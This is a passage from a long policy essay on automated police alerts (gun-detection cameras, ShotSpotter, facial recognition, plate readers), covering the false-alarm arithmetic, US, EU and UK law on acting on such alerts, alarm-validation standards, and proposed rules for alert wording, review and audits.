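Anyone who receives an alert can report it to the police, even after reviewers have cancelled it, as happened at Kenwood. If fifteen people receive a cancelled alert and each has an independent 1% chance of acting on it, the chance that at least one does is 14%. Each extra recipient then adds risk, even if they all mean to help. Downer notes that backup systems need further systems to manage them, which can also fail, as the cancellation message did at Kenwood.

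Charles County, also in Maryland, sends the same software's alerts only to its security team. According to a news article reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, the district's security director said it had had no false positives. He or she probably meant that no false alert had gone beyond the team, since the software almost certainly made some mistakes. The comparison doesn't prove that sending alerts to fewer people made the difference, but the arithmetic supports that explanation.

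Extra checks can also make people elsewhere in the system take more risks. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. His three reasons were this kind of overcompensation, shared errors, and shirking. A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of them.

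A gun detection company could lower its alert threshold too far because it expects reviewers to remove the extra false alerts. If false alerts rose from 990 to 3,300, a reviewer who passed 30% of them would send police to 990 false alarms, as many as the original system would have without a reviewer. The lower threshold might catch a few more real guns, but it would cancel out the reviewer's protection against mistaken police responses. A school district could notice the change by counting the alerts that reach its reviewers as well as those that reach the police.

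## When may officers lawfully act on an alert?

American courts decide whether a stop or an arrest was lawful by looking at what the officer knew at the time, not by multiplying error rates. That knowledge must meet one of two thresholds, both based on the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. *Reasonable suspicion* permits a brief stop to investigate, often called a Terry stop after the 1968 Supreme Court case that approved the practice. The officer must be able to name specific facts that point to the person stopped. An arrest requires *probable cause*, a higher threshold.

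An officer needs neither reasonable suspicion nor probable cause to walk up to someone and ask a question, as long as a reasonable person would feel free to leave. Few people would feel free to leave when eight police cars pull up. If officers also draw guns and use handcuffs, a court may treat the stop as an arrest, which requires probable cause.

### Thresholds without numbers

In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the Supreme Court called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was. The Court held that police could arrest one of the men on the theory that any or all of them were involved. So probable cause doesn't seem to require that a suspect be more likely guilty than not. Reasonable suspicion requires even less. Justice Dougherty (2026), in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania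 v. Jamar Foster*, quotes Supreme Court rulings that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy.

Courts have some good reasons not to set a numerical threshold. Officers usually act on observations nobody has statistics for, such as seeing a man hurry away from a house at 2 a.m. A fixed percentage would also lead to arguments about which statistics to use, since an alert's precision varies with the place and the date.

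But police can, at least in principle, measure how often an automated alert is right. Without that number, a court may treat very different alerts alike. Lawyers would use the term "facial recognition match" both for London's live alerts, which pick the right face more than 99% of the time, and for each candidate in the earlier example of a search through 8 million photographs, who had an 11% chance of being the culprit.

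Cases on drug-sniffing dogs are probably the closest precedent. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can provide probable cause by itself. Florida's highest court had wanted records of how often the dog was wrong in the field. The Supreme Court gave more weight to controlled tests, because a dog that seems to be wrong may have smelled drugs that were well hidden or no longer there. Similarly, a gunshot alert may be right even if officers find no casings. But controlled tests of dogs, like live-fire tests of ShotSpotter, can't show how often alerts are right on the street.

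A defendant can sometimes challenge the dog's reliability in court. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a ruling that this right doesn't extend to searches made under a warrant, where the defendant can challenge only the truthfulness of the officer's sworn statement. If courts treat software the same way, someone arrested on a warrant after a facial recognition search will have to show that police misled the judge, not just that the software is often wrong.

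### Can software supply the suspicion?

The law professor Michael Rich examined this question in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016). An automated suspicion algorithm uses patterns in data to identify people who are likely to be committing crimes. Older tools mostly gave officers facts, such as a plate number, and left them to decide whether the facts were suspicious. The algorithms Rich describes also assess whether the facts are suspicious.

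Rich concluded that such a prediction could contribute to reasonable suspicion or probable cause but couldn't be enough alone, because officers must weigh all the circumstances and an algorithm can account only for those in its data. For example, a program might flag someone who stops briefly at forty houses a day, but an officer who sees a mailbag will realize that the person is delivering mail. Rich also thought that existing doctrine was inadequate for judging these systems, and proposed ways outside the courts to ensure their accuracy.

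Kiel Brennan-Marquez, another legal scholar, argued in 2017 that accuracy isn't enough either, because a judge needs an explanation of why someone is suspect. One objection is that an accurate but unexplained alert might lead police to stop fewer innocent people than an officer's plausible story would. Choosing between accuracy and explanation is hard in theory, but police rarely know the precision of their alerts, so they can't yet claim enough accuracy to justify giving up the explanation.

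Later scholarship focuses more on what judges and defendants get to see. Fan (2025) proposes updating the probable cause standard for identifications based on big data, telling defendants about these identifications before trial, and using expert witnesses to explain their weaknesses to juries. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, examines software that drafts police reports from recorded audio. Judges use those reports to decide whether police had probable cause, so software could both generate a suspicion and draft the account that justifies it.

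Sometimes police don't need to defend the prediction. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), they may stop a driver for any traffic violation they observe, whatever their real motive. Cushing (2026) notes that the traffic stops prompted by the Border Patrol's analysis of financial records are pretextual. If the driver did have a broken tail light, for example, a court can uphold the stop without asking whether the analysis was sound.

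### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

A federal judge has ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque, and he sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On 6 November 2026, the judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss the case. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, adds that a detective can't rely on the software to determine probable cause.

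Kilmer had a warrant, which usually protects an officer. But Meredith found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer wouldn't have got it if he had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. The application apparently didn't make clear that the identification rested on an uncorroborated match. According to CaraComp, Osorio's face shape and features in photographs also differed visibly from those of the man in the surveillance footage.

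Kilmer also claimed *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Meredith denied it at this early stage, evidently considering the ordinary rules on probable cause clear enough even though the technology is new. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and could still win, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

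Many police officers already accept that a facial recognition match alone is not probable cause. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* (2025) quotes Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, on a detective who offered a match as probable cause: "I would probably kick you out of my office." Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno testified that the match had needed corroboration and had none.

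It is harder to say what counts as corroboration. After a facial recognition search, a carjacking victim picked Porcha Woodruff from a photo lineup, and Detroit police wrongly arrested her. She sued the officer who prepared the warrant and lost. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. The officer wasn't immediately aware of any evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice.

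As the earlier lineup example showed, a witness's choice may add almost no evidence when the software has already found a close look-alike, so a court that requires corroboration but accepts such a lineup barely raises the standard for acting on an alert.

Defendants may have more success challenging what police left out of a warrant application. Under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) and later cases, a court can ask whether the warrant would still have been justified if the application had been honest and complete. The ACLU argues that no reasonable magistrate would have approved Robert Dillon's arrest after seeing the evidence in his favour. According to the ACLU of Ohio, the trial judge in the Cleveland murder case threw out evidence from a search because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. The group says police had concealed their use of facial recognition.

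These challenges depend on somebody discovering the omission. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* points out that defence lawyers can't properly contest probable cause if they don't know that an algorithm made the identification. Judges signing the warrant have the same problem. NPAP (2025), a group of lawyers who bring police misconduct cases, argues that judges already give too little scrutiny to warrant applications based on secondhand information. The group is mainly concerned with confidential informants, but a match relayed by another department is also secondhand.

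### Gunshots and whoever is nearby

A gunshot alert doesn't identify anyone, so the legal question is when it justifies stopping a person near the noise. In *United States v. Rickmon*, Judge Flaum (2020) gave the first answer from a federal appeals court.

At about 4:40 one morning in Peoria, Illinois, ShotSpotter reported two shots on a short dead-end street, and then three more. A dispatcher told officers that a caller had seen several cars and a man on foot leaving. About five minutes later, Officer Travis Ellefritz stopped the only car on the street, with his gun drawn. Terrill Rickmon, the passenger, had a bullet wound in his leg and a pistol under his seat, which his criminal record barred him from having.

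The court upheld the stop because of several facts taken together, including the call, the hour, the danger and the empty street. But it compared ShotSpotter to an anonymous tipster and wrote, "we question whether a single ShotSpotter alert would amount to reasonable suspicion." Chief Judge Wood dissented, arguing that nothing distinguished the car except that "it existed". Ellefritz had admitted that he would have stopped any car he saw there, and Rickmon appeared to be a victim of the shooting.

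Three later decisions also upheld stops, but judges disagreed about the reasons. In *United States v. Jones* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, relied on the alert and the other circumstances together, according to the DLG Learning Center. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) reports that in Wisconsin's *State v. Nimmer* (2022), three justices said police need less suspicion when the crime is more serious, while three others gave the alert no special weight.

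In May 2026, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court voted five to two to uphold a stop in *Foster*. An officer had arrived within seconds of a second alert and found only Jamar Foster and a companion, who was moving around in their parked car. Foster walked away towards a house. The majority declined to apply the rules on anonymous tips and instead asked whether all the facts together were suspicious.

Donohue (2026) dissented in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*. According to Dougherty's summary, Donohue argued that the reported location could have been off by more than 30 yards and that the system's delay gave the shooter at least 40 to 60 seconds to leave. The majority still considered the response very quick, but it rejected the claim that the street was in a high-crime area, because the officer had said only that it had been a "hot spot" in the past. Requiring evidence for such claims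 would make it harder for police to justify a stop by vaguely citing an area's past alerts, as some Chicago officers did.

None of these courts seriously tested how often ShotSpotter is wrong. In *Rickmon*, the record didn't show how many false alerts Peoria had received, and in *Foster* nobody disputed that the noises were gunshots. The error rate can make a large difference. Suppose that, if there was a shooting, there is a 30% chance that the only car on the street was involved. With New York's range of possible precision, from 13% to 95%, the overall chance that the car was involved in a shooting could be from about 4% to 28%.

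The Supreme Court is pushing judges to consider all the facts together. In *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), it reversed a local court for not doing so, as Law360's *Justice Jackson Faults Quick Reversal In DC Stop Case* reports. This is sensible when the facts are independent. A 911 call from someone who saw a gun, for example, adds a lot to an alert. But a second alert from the same microphones about the same fireworks adds little, and a judge who counts the two alerts separately will overestimate the evidence.

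Courts also disagree about whether an emergency can justify stopping people without suspecting any of them in particular. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states said no, even though the officers had heard the gunfire themselves. *Bang!*, a law review article, describes an emerging split between that court and those that decided *Rickmon* and *Jones*. It also argues that police use of ShotSpotter is unconstitutional because its only purpose is general crime prevention, like that of the drug checkpoints the Supreme Court struck down in 2000. That comparison seems strained, since police at a checkpoint stop drivers without any report of a particular event, which an alert at least provides.

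*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) may be the most relevant precedent for cameras that detect guns. An anonymous caller had said that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun, and the Supreme Court held that the tip alone didn't justify stopping and frisking him. The Court left open whether the same would be true at a school. An alert with a picture gives officers more to check than the caller did, but at Kenwood the picture was a reason to doubt the alert.

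### When the mistake was somebody else's

Police couldn't work if officers had to reinvestigate every bulletin. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a stop that officers made because of another department's wanted flyer. If the department that issued a flyer had no reasonable suspicion, a stop based on the flyer is unlawful, but the officers who relied on it may still have a good-faith defence against a lawsuit.

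Courts are similarly forgiving about database errors. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), Alabama police arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn months earlier without updating its computer. The Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the drugs and gun the police found, because the mistake was isolated negligence. It suggested that reckless record-keeping could change the result. Evidence from a search under a faulty warrant is also usually admissible if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Lexipol's *Does “Copy and Paste” Affidavit Amount to “Reckless Disregard” of the Facts?* lists the exceptions, which include deliberately or recklessly misleading the judge.

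Rules about excluding evidence don't help an innocent driver, because police find no evidence to exclude. The remaining remedy is to sue, but it can be hard to find anyone who is liable. After Amber Newell's stop in Wisconsin, Brookfield's officers could say they had relied on Milwaukee's listing. Milwaukee's staff had failed to remove the listing, but under federal civil rights law a city is generally liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. One clerk's carelessness usually isn't enough. The camera's supplier could say the camera had read the plate correctly. Newell might have a negligence claim under state law, but states often limit such claims against public bodies.

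Courts can narrow this gap by requiring officers to check. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a camera misread one digit of Denise Green's licence plate. The officers who received the alert couldn't confirm the plate in the dark and radioed it to others. A sergeant assumed they had confirmed it, and police stopped Green at gunpoint without anyone comparing the full plate with the alert. A federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find this unreasonable. The decision makes it riskier for an officer to assume that someone else has checked.

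The law on information that officers never received is less helpful to people like Taki Allen at Kenwood. In *Rickmon*, the court refused to count a 911 call that the dispatcher hadn't passed on, because an officer can't justify a stop with facts he didn't know. By the same reasoning, officers who never heard about a cancellation could argue that it shouldn't count against them. Allen's lawyers might reply, citing *Hensley*, that the county police had no suspicion to pass on, since one of their own staff had helped cancel the alert. No court has ruled on that question.

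### Detroit's settlement and the states

Detroit accepted stricter rules in June 2024, when it settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000. The ACLU's complaint had quoted James Craig, a former Detroit police chief, as saying the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used nothing else.

Under the settlement, Detroit's officers may not arrest anyone based only on a match, or only on a match followed by a photo lineup. They may not hold a lineup after a match unless independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

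The lineup rule directly addresses the weakness in Woodruff's case. Some guilty people will go free under it when police have only a match and a truthful witness, but it would probably have prevented most of the known wrongful arrests.

State rules are usually weaker. CaraComp counts fifteen states with limits on police facial recognition by the end of 2024. It says seven don't allow a match to be the only basis for an arrest, and Montana and Utah require warrants. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional evidence that police obtained independently. If a statute bans only arrests based solely on a match, a detective may claim that comparing the photographs by eye provides a second basis.

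New Jersey may join these states. In November 2026, ID Tech reported that a legislative committee there had advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. Virginia has applied a similar idea to licence plate readers. Under its 2025 law, a reader's alert isn't reasonable suspicion by itself, so before stopping a vehicle an officer must develop independent suspicion or confirm that the vehicle matches the record.

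National rules seem likely to take longer. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) criticises the federal government's AI framework for ignoring the Fourth Amendment's limits on the government's own searches. The framework also opposes creating a new federal body to make rules for AI.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both the systems and how officers use them. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or locating someone suspected of a serious crime listed in the Act. It also bans using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This would cover some lists of people considered likely to offend, but not maps of places where crime is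 considered likely. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

Other police uses of facial recognition count as *high-risk*. Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, disregard their output and stop them. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Reviewers' performance in experiments casts doubt on whether awareness is enough.

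The Act bars anyone from acting on a match from remote biometric identification, which includes searching stored faces for a match to a camera image, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is stricter than anything in *Osorio*, but the Act doesn't say that the second person must be unaware of the first person's answer. EU or national law may exempt police from the two-person check as disproportionate. A separate provision forbids police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of such a search.

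These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't explicitly include gunshot or weapon detectors, so the duties might not apply to a camera like Kenwood's.

### Britain

In England and Wales, an officer who arrests someone without a warrant needs reasonable grounds both to suspect the person and to believe that the arrest is necessary. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that the arresting officer must personally hold the suspicion. Information from a colleague can justify it, but an order to make the arrest can't. An officer who knows only that "the system matched him" may therefore struggle to justify the arrest. The necessity test also gives officers a reason to consider an alibi before making an arrest, as Alvi Choudhury wanted them to.

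The main court cases have concerned live facial recognition cameras. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the cameras unlawfully, partly because its policies gave officers too much discretion over where to use them and whom to put on the watchlist. The force had also failed to investigate properly whether the software was biased.

Shaun Thompson, whom police stopped near London Bridge after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the Metropolitan Police's newer policy, arguing that it still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The High Court ruled for the police in 2026. The decision supports the force's policy on using the cameras, but whether a particular alert justifies detaining someone who has shown valid identification is a separate question.

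To use facial recognition, police have relied on common-law powers, data protection law, human rights law and official guidance, without a statute written for the technology. In December 2025, the Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework, including when police should be able to use the technology and who should oversee them.

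## What standards should alerting systems and their interfaces meet?

Courts decide whether officers acted lawfully on an alert, but they seldom specify how accurate alerts must be or what a message about a possible gun should contain. Those requirements come mostly from contracts and voluntary standards. The best precedent is the burglar alarm, which sent police out on false alarms long before cameras could detect weapons.

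### Verified response in Salt Lake City

In the late 1990s, police in Salt Lake City answered between 8,000 and 11,000 alarms a year, about 99% of them false. Officers took up to 40 minutes to arrive and were becoming complacent, according to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001).

In December 2000 the city adopted *verified response*, under which police went to a burglar alarm only if someone had seen signs of a break-in, in person or on camera. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, explain that alarm companies sent private guards instead, usually for $35 a visit. If a guard found a forced door, the police treated it as a top-priority call.

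Police responses to alarms in Salt Lake City fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001. The police department's *Verified Response* reports a first-year saving of 8,482 officer hours and about $509,000.

The alarms that police still answered were no more reliable than before. Only 64 of the 9,439 were valid in 2000 and 5 of the 898 in 2001, less than 1% in both years. Most of the remaining calls came from panic and robbery buttons, which the rule exempted because a person had pressed them. Exempting urgent alerts can therefore leave police with fewer calls that are still mostly false, and companies that sell weapon detection would have a good argument for being exempt.

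The effect on crime is less certain. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities and estimate that it had 26% fewer burglaries than it would have had without the policy, but they don't claim to have proved causation. The city recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000 and 2,172 in 2005, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison cities. A SecurityInfoWatch opinion column, *Verified Response Law Isn't Working*, complained after five years that crime was no lower. Both can be true if burglaries would otherwise have risen.

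Police also reached the most urgent calls sooner, by an average of 52 seconds in the first year and more than five and a half minutes in the second. Fewer alarm calls probably helped, but nearly all of the drop in alarm calls came before the larger improvement, and a wider interstate highway may have sped up traffic.

Results elsewhere depended on enforcement. False alarms reported to police fell by 97% within two years in Milwaukee but by only 7% in Broomfield, Colorado, where the city rarely fined anyone and let officers answer unverified alarms when they had time. Police also have alternatives to refusing to respond. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs reports that Montgomery County, Maryland, cut responses to false alarms by 60% by registering alarm users, making alarm companies check more carefully, and fining people for any remaining false alarms.

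Nobody should send an unarmed guard to find out whether a teenager has a gun, but a reviewer can often check a weapon alert from a desk because it includes a picture. Motion sensors in 2000 usually provided no image to check.

### Grading alarms for dispatchers

The alarm industry has since developed a way to tell dispatchers how much is known about an alarm. The Monitoring Association, a US trade body, defines five levels in its *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 2024 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024). The examples in the table follow a 2024 revision of the full text, *Alarm Validation Scoring (AVS) Standard* (2024).

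| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No call to the police | The owner cancels the alarm |
| 1 | Little or no further information | A sensor goes off and nobody can explain why |
| 2 | Someone is there, or very probably there, with unknown intent | A camera shows a stranger |
| 3 | Confirmed threat to property | A camera shows a broken window |
| 4 | Confirmed threat to life | A camera shows someone threatening a person with a weapon |

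Every burglar alarm starts at Level 1. An operator reviews any video or audio and, unless there is an obvious emergency, usually tries to phone the owner. The operator then raises or lowers the level and reports the result to the dispatcher in standard wording. A customer's instructions alone can't raise the level, so a shopkeeper can't order a Level 4 response to every alarm.

The scale's main weakness is that it uses one number for both how sure the operator is and how serious the situation would be. A clear view of a burglar and a doubtful view of a gun need different responses, but the scale has no level for a possible threat to life. Software can also confirm a Level 4 threat without human review.

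The Monitoring Association's *Active Threat (Detection) Notification (ATN) Standard* (2025) applies a similar scheme to weapons and gunshots, with groups from A (an active shooter) to E (no call to the police). Group C is for a detected weapon that no person has confirmed, yet the model script has the operator announce it to the dispatcher as "Analytics Confirmed". A sound detected only by microphones can go into Group A if software confirms it, and the operator then reports an "Active shooter event". The dispatcher would reasonably picture a gunman, although two programs might have misclassified a firework as a gunshot.

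The standard usefully requires monitoring centres to tell the police if they learn that there is no emergency, keep records for at least twelve months, and note which version of the software analysed the recording. But the centres audit themselves, and they check whether the operator chose the right group given the information available at the time, not whether there was a gun.

The audits can also be very small. For weapon alerts, a centre may check as few as five events every 90 days, and it must take corrective action if it classified fewer than 80% correctly. A centre that misclassified half its alerts would still pass a five-event audit about 19% of the time. The burglar alarm standard is much better because it requires at least 50 events.

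### Testing people and machines together

Facial recognition has more developed standards, but most of them cover the software and the reviewer separately. Edakoth and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 19795, the international standards for testing biometric systems, concentrates on the accuracy of algorithms. Parts of it cover the staff who operate the equipment, but not the people who review its matches.

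Many examiners follow guidelines from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which define the job of reviewing a candidate list. According to Edakoth and colleagues, though, these guidelines treat the review as independent of the algorithm and set out procedures instead of measuring how well the whole system performs. The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022) from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, explicitly excludes facial recognition algorithms.

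A police force could therefore buy software that did well in an ISO test, train reviewers to follow the FISWG guidelines, and still not know how many false matches would get past both. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers missed many more of some algorithms' mistakes than of others'.

OSAC's guidance for live cameras, *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), calls for tests under realistic operating conditions and includes a section on measuring operators' decisions. The framework is advisory and doesn't cover searches of stored photographs, which led to most of the known wrongful arrests.

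In a simple combined test, the force would mix false matches from its own software with true ones and count how many of each its reviewers accepted. If they accepted 20 of 100 false matches, their true acceptance rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%. That is precise enough to distinguish a useful reviewer from one who approves half of the software's mistakes.

### Accuracy that outsiders can check

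The requirements proposed below go further than any of these standards. The most basic is that a police force publish the precision of each type of alert, measured locally and with a margin of error. A national figure isn't enough, because base rates differ from place to place. Without a margin of error, a percentage can make a small sample look like solid evidence.

| Result | Plausible true rate (95% confidence) |
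|---|---|
| 90 of 100 alerts right | 83–95% right |
| 360 of 400 alerts right | 87–93% right |
| No errors in 100 alerts | Up to 3% wrong |
| No errors in 300 alerts | Up to 1% wrong |
| No errors in 3,000 alerts | Up to 0.1% wrong |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many alerts. The last three rows come from a short calculation. If 1% of alerts were wrong, the chance of 300 in a row being right would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a perfect run of 300 is fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. For a perfect run of any length, dividing 3 by the number of alerts gives nearly the same limit as this calculation.

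These ranges assume that the alerts are independent. Thirty alerts about the same janitor's broom provide little more evidence than one. Police should also report how many alerts they couldn't resolve, and calculate precision twice, first counting all of those as right and then counting them all as wrong. For New York's gunshot alerts in June 2023, this would have given a range of 13% to 95%. That range is very wide, but publishing it would have shown the city council what the police knew.

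To check compliance, an auditor could recalculate the figures from the raw records and investigate a random sample of alerts again.

A force should also test a system at the base rate of actual use before any officer responds to its alerts. In a silent trial, the software would run on a school's own cameras for a month or two and send alerts only to reviewers. This can show how many false alerts that school will get, which a vendor's demonstration can't. If each of 7,000 cameras produced one false alert a year, reviewers would see about 19 a day.

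A real gun is unlikely to appear at the school during such a trial, so testers would have to carry replicas past the cameras in an empty building. If the software detected all 30 replicas, that would show only that it probably misses fewer than 10% under those conditions. The vendor should state in advance how many false alerts per day and how many missed replicas to expect, and the system would fail if the results were clearly worse than those figures.

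Both requirements depend on recording an outcome for every alert. Each alert needs a number that stays with it through the reviewer's decision, the dispatch record and the police report. The outcome could be "right", "wrong", "unknown" or "nobody went", but not left blank. Linking the records this way would help settle disputes like the one over arrest totals in Detroit.

An auditor could pick 50 alerts at random from the vendor's log and check whether police records show an outcome for each. If all 50 have one, the share of all alerts in the log without a recorded outcome is probably below 6%.

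### What the message and the screen should show

An alert should describe what the sensor picked up, not what that might mean. A camera can show a dark object in someone's hand, and a microphone can pick up three loud bangs, but neither can detect an "active shooter". The best evidence is Taylor's simulator experiment, in which officers who had heard about a gun were more likely to shoot a man who drew a phone. The experiment didn't compare "a gun" with "a dark object", so the benefit of more careful wording is plausible but unproven.

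Someone who had no part in the incident could test compliance by comparing the message with the recording and crossing out every word the recording doesn't support.

Every message should also show whether a person, software alone, or nobody has checked the alert. The report that reached Kenwood's patrol officers lacked this information. Each month, a supervisor could ask a sample of officers who had responded to alerts whether anyone had checked the alert before they arrived, and compare their answers with the log. If many were wrong, the label would not be informing officers, even if it appeared on every screen.

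Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the software's score, since a "same person" label led volunteers to accept more false matches in the experiment by Howard and colleagues. Hiding the score can't completely remove the software's influence, because reviewers know it sends them only suspicious cases. Showing the score afterwards is reasonable, since some display experiments found that information from an accurate system improved people's answers. The log should keep both judgments and their times, so an auditor could see how often reviewers changed their minds and whether they were right to.

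Finally, alerts and cancellations should use a single channel. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General recommended that Baltimore County's staff view alerts in one app. The app should have one live page for each alert, so that anyone who opens it sees the current status and anyone already viewing the picture sees the status change. People will still take screenshots, so printing the time and "check current status" across the picture would at least warn anyone who receives one.

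A drill would be a good test of whether recipients notice a cancellation. Staff would issue a practice alert, cancel it, and ask every recipient two minutes later whether it was still active. Twenty drills with fifteen recipients each would produce 300 answers. If all were correct, that would suggest that fewer than 1% of cancellations go unnoticed, although people who expect a drill are probably more attentive than a principal on an ordinary evening.

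### Matching the response to the evidence

Police should decide in advance how much force each grade of alert can justify by itself. The grade would need separate parts for how certain the report is and how dangerous the situation would be if it were true. For an unclear picture of a possible gun, with no threats and no shots, officers could stop at a distance, stay behind cover and watch. If a reviewer had clearly seen someone threatening people with a gun, officers would go in ready to shoot.

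Officers could always do more based on what they saw themselves. They may also, understandably, refuse to approach someone who may have a gun with their own pistols holstered. A possible compromise is holding the pistol low, which reduced mistaken shootings in Taylor's second experiment.

Body camera recordings would show whether the grades changed officers' behavior, such as whether they pointed guns at people less often after unclear alerts than after confirmed ones.

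Police should have corroboration before they make an arrest. The US Department of Justice recommends that police use facial recognition results only as leads, never as the sole basis for an identification or for probable cause, and that they review several top candidates before focusing on one. This advice is sensible, but it still lets a detective count a lineup as a second basis.

Under a stricter test, a warrant application would have to connect the suspect to the crime without relying on the match, the lineup or any other judgment based on the suspect's appearance. In Robert Dillon's case, there was apparently no other evidence. An auditor could apply this test to a random sample of warrants without knowing anything about facial recognition.

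Some guilty people would stay free longer under this rule. Police could still investigate them, and a phone record or a fingerprint found a week later would make a stronger case than a second person's opinion of the same face.

### Rewriting one alert

Suppose a school camera detects a dark object in the hand of a teenager sitting on a bench, and the first reviewer can't tell what it is. The table compares typical wording with a version that follows the proposed rules. Both versions are invented, and the times are roughly those at Kenwood.

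| Time and recipient | Typical wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04, reviewer | Gun detected, 90% | Unchecked camera image from the bench outside the gym. Dark object in a seated person's right hand. |
| 7:06, dispatcher | Weapon confirmed at high school | Possible handgun, not confirmed. One person has checked the image and can't tell. No threats or shots reported. Live video attached. |
| 7:07, officers | Man with a gun at the high school | Possible handgun, not confirmed, held by a teenager sitting with three others. Stop out of sight, watch the video and wait for an update. |
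| 7:09, everyone | Separate text message: alert cancelled | The live page changes to "Cancelled at 7:09, snack packet". The dispatcher radios the officers and each one acknowledges. |

The rewritten version omits the 90% figure because nobody has checked it against local results. If the school had enough records, the message could include how many of the last hundred similar alerts were triggered by guns.

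The phrase "not confirmed" comes right after "possible handgun" because people tend to drop a caveat when it is in a separate sentence. A hurried dispatcher could still shorten the message to "handgun at the high school", so dispatch software should insert the two phrases as a single item. The principal doesn't appear in the first three rows because the reviewers would contact staff in the building only if staff needed to do something, such as lock the doors.

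Before adopting the wording, police could test it in a simulator by repeating Taylor's trespass call. Reliably detecting a fall in mistaken shootings from 62% to 40% would take about 80 officers for each version of the message. The test should also include scenarios in which the man draws a gun, to find out whether the cautious version makes officers dangerously slow to react.

### Delay, indifference and control of the data

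Reviewing an alert needn't delay the police if they start driving at the same time. At Kenwood, the review took less time than the drive, so officers could have set off at once and turned around on the way, provided that the cancellation reached them. Starting both together addresses the most serious objection to review, which is that people could die while a reviewer studies a picture. When someone is already shooting, police shouldn't wait for the review to finish.

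A time limit would protect against a slow or absent reviewer. If nobody had made a decision within, say, 60 seconds, the alert would go to the dispatcher marked "unchecked". The force would publish how often that happened, because a reviewer who regularly missed the deadline would be no safeguard.

It is also unclear how much arriving a minute or two sooner helps in most cases. Duke Law School's Wilson Center for Science and Justice notes that Fayetteville's data couldn't show whether faster arrivals after gunshot alerts helped victims. A force that recorded injuries and arrival times for every alert could begin to answer this.

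Officers may also ignore any message marked "not confirmed". Salt Lake City's experience suggests that this can happen, since its officers grew complacent about alarms that were nearly always false, although they had no way to tell the few promising alarms from the rest. It is often right to give the weakest alerts lower priority, as the Fayetteville evaluation suggested for single-shot alerts without a 911 call. But officers may gradually stop responding to lower-priority alerts altogether, so the force should set a maximum response time for each grade and publish how often it meets that limit.

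Grades can also drift upwards, because an alarm company whose customers want quick service has a reason to choose Level 3 when Level 2 would be more accurate. Publishing how often alarms at each level turn out to be real would expose this. If Level 3 alarms were real no more often than Level 2 alarms, dispatchers would have no reason to treat them differently.

Vendors also hold much of the evidence. The Monitoring Association's weapon alert standard allows for cases in which the camera's manufacturer stores the video and the monitoring centre keeps only an operator's written description. An auditor can't tell from a description whether the operator misread the picture. Before signing a contract, public agencies should therefore insist on receiving a copy of every alert with its recording, score and software version. A small school district may have little power to demand this, but a state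 could require it of every vendor, or several districts could buy together.

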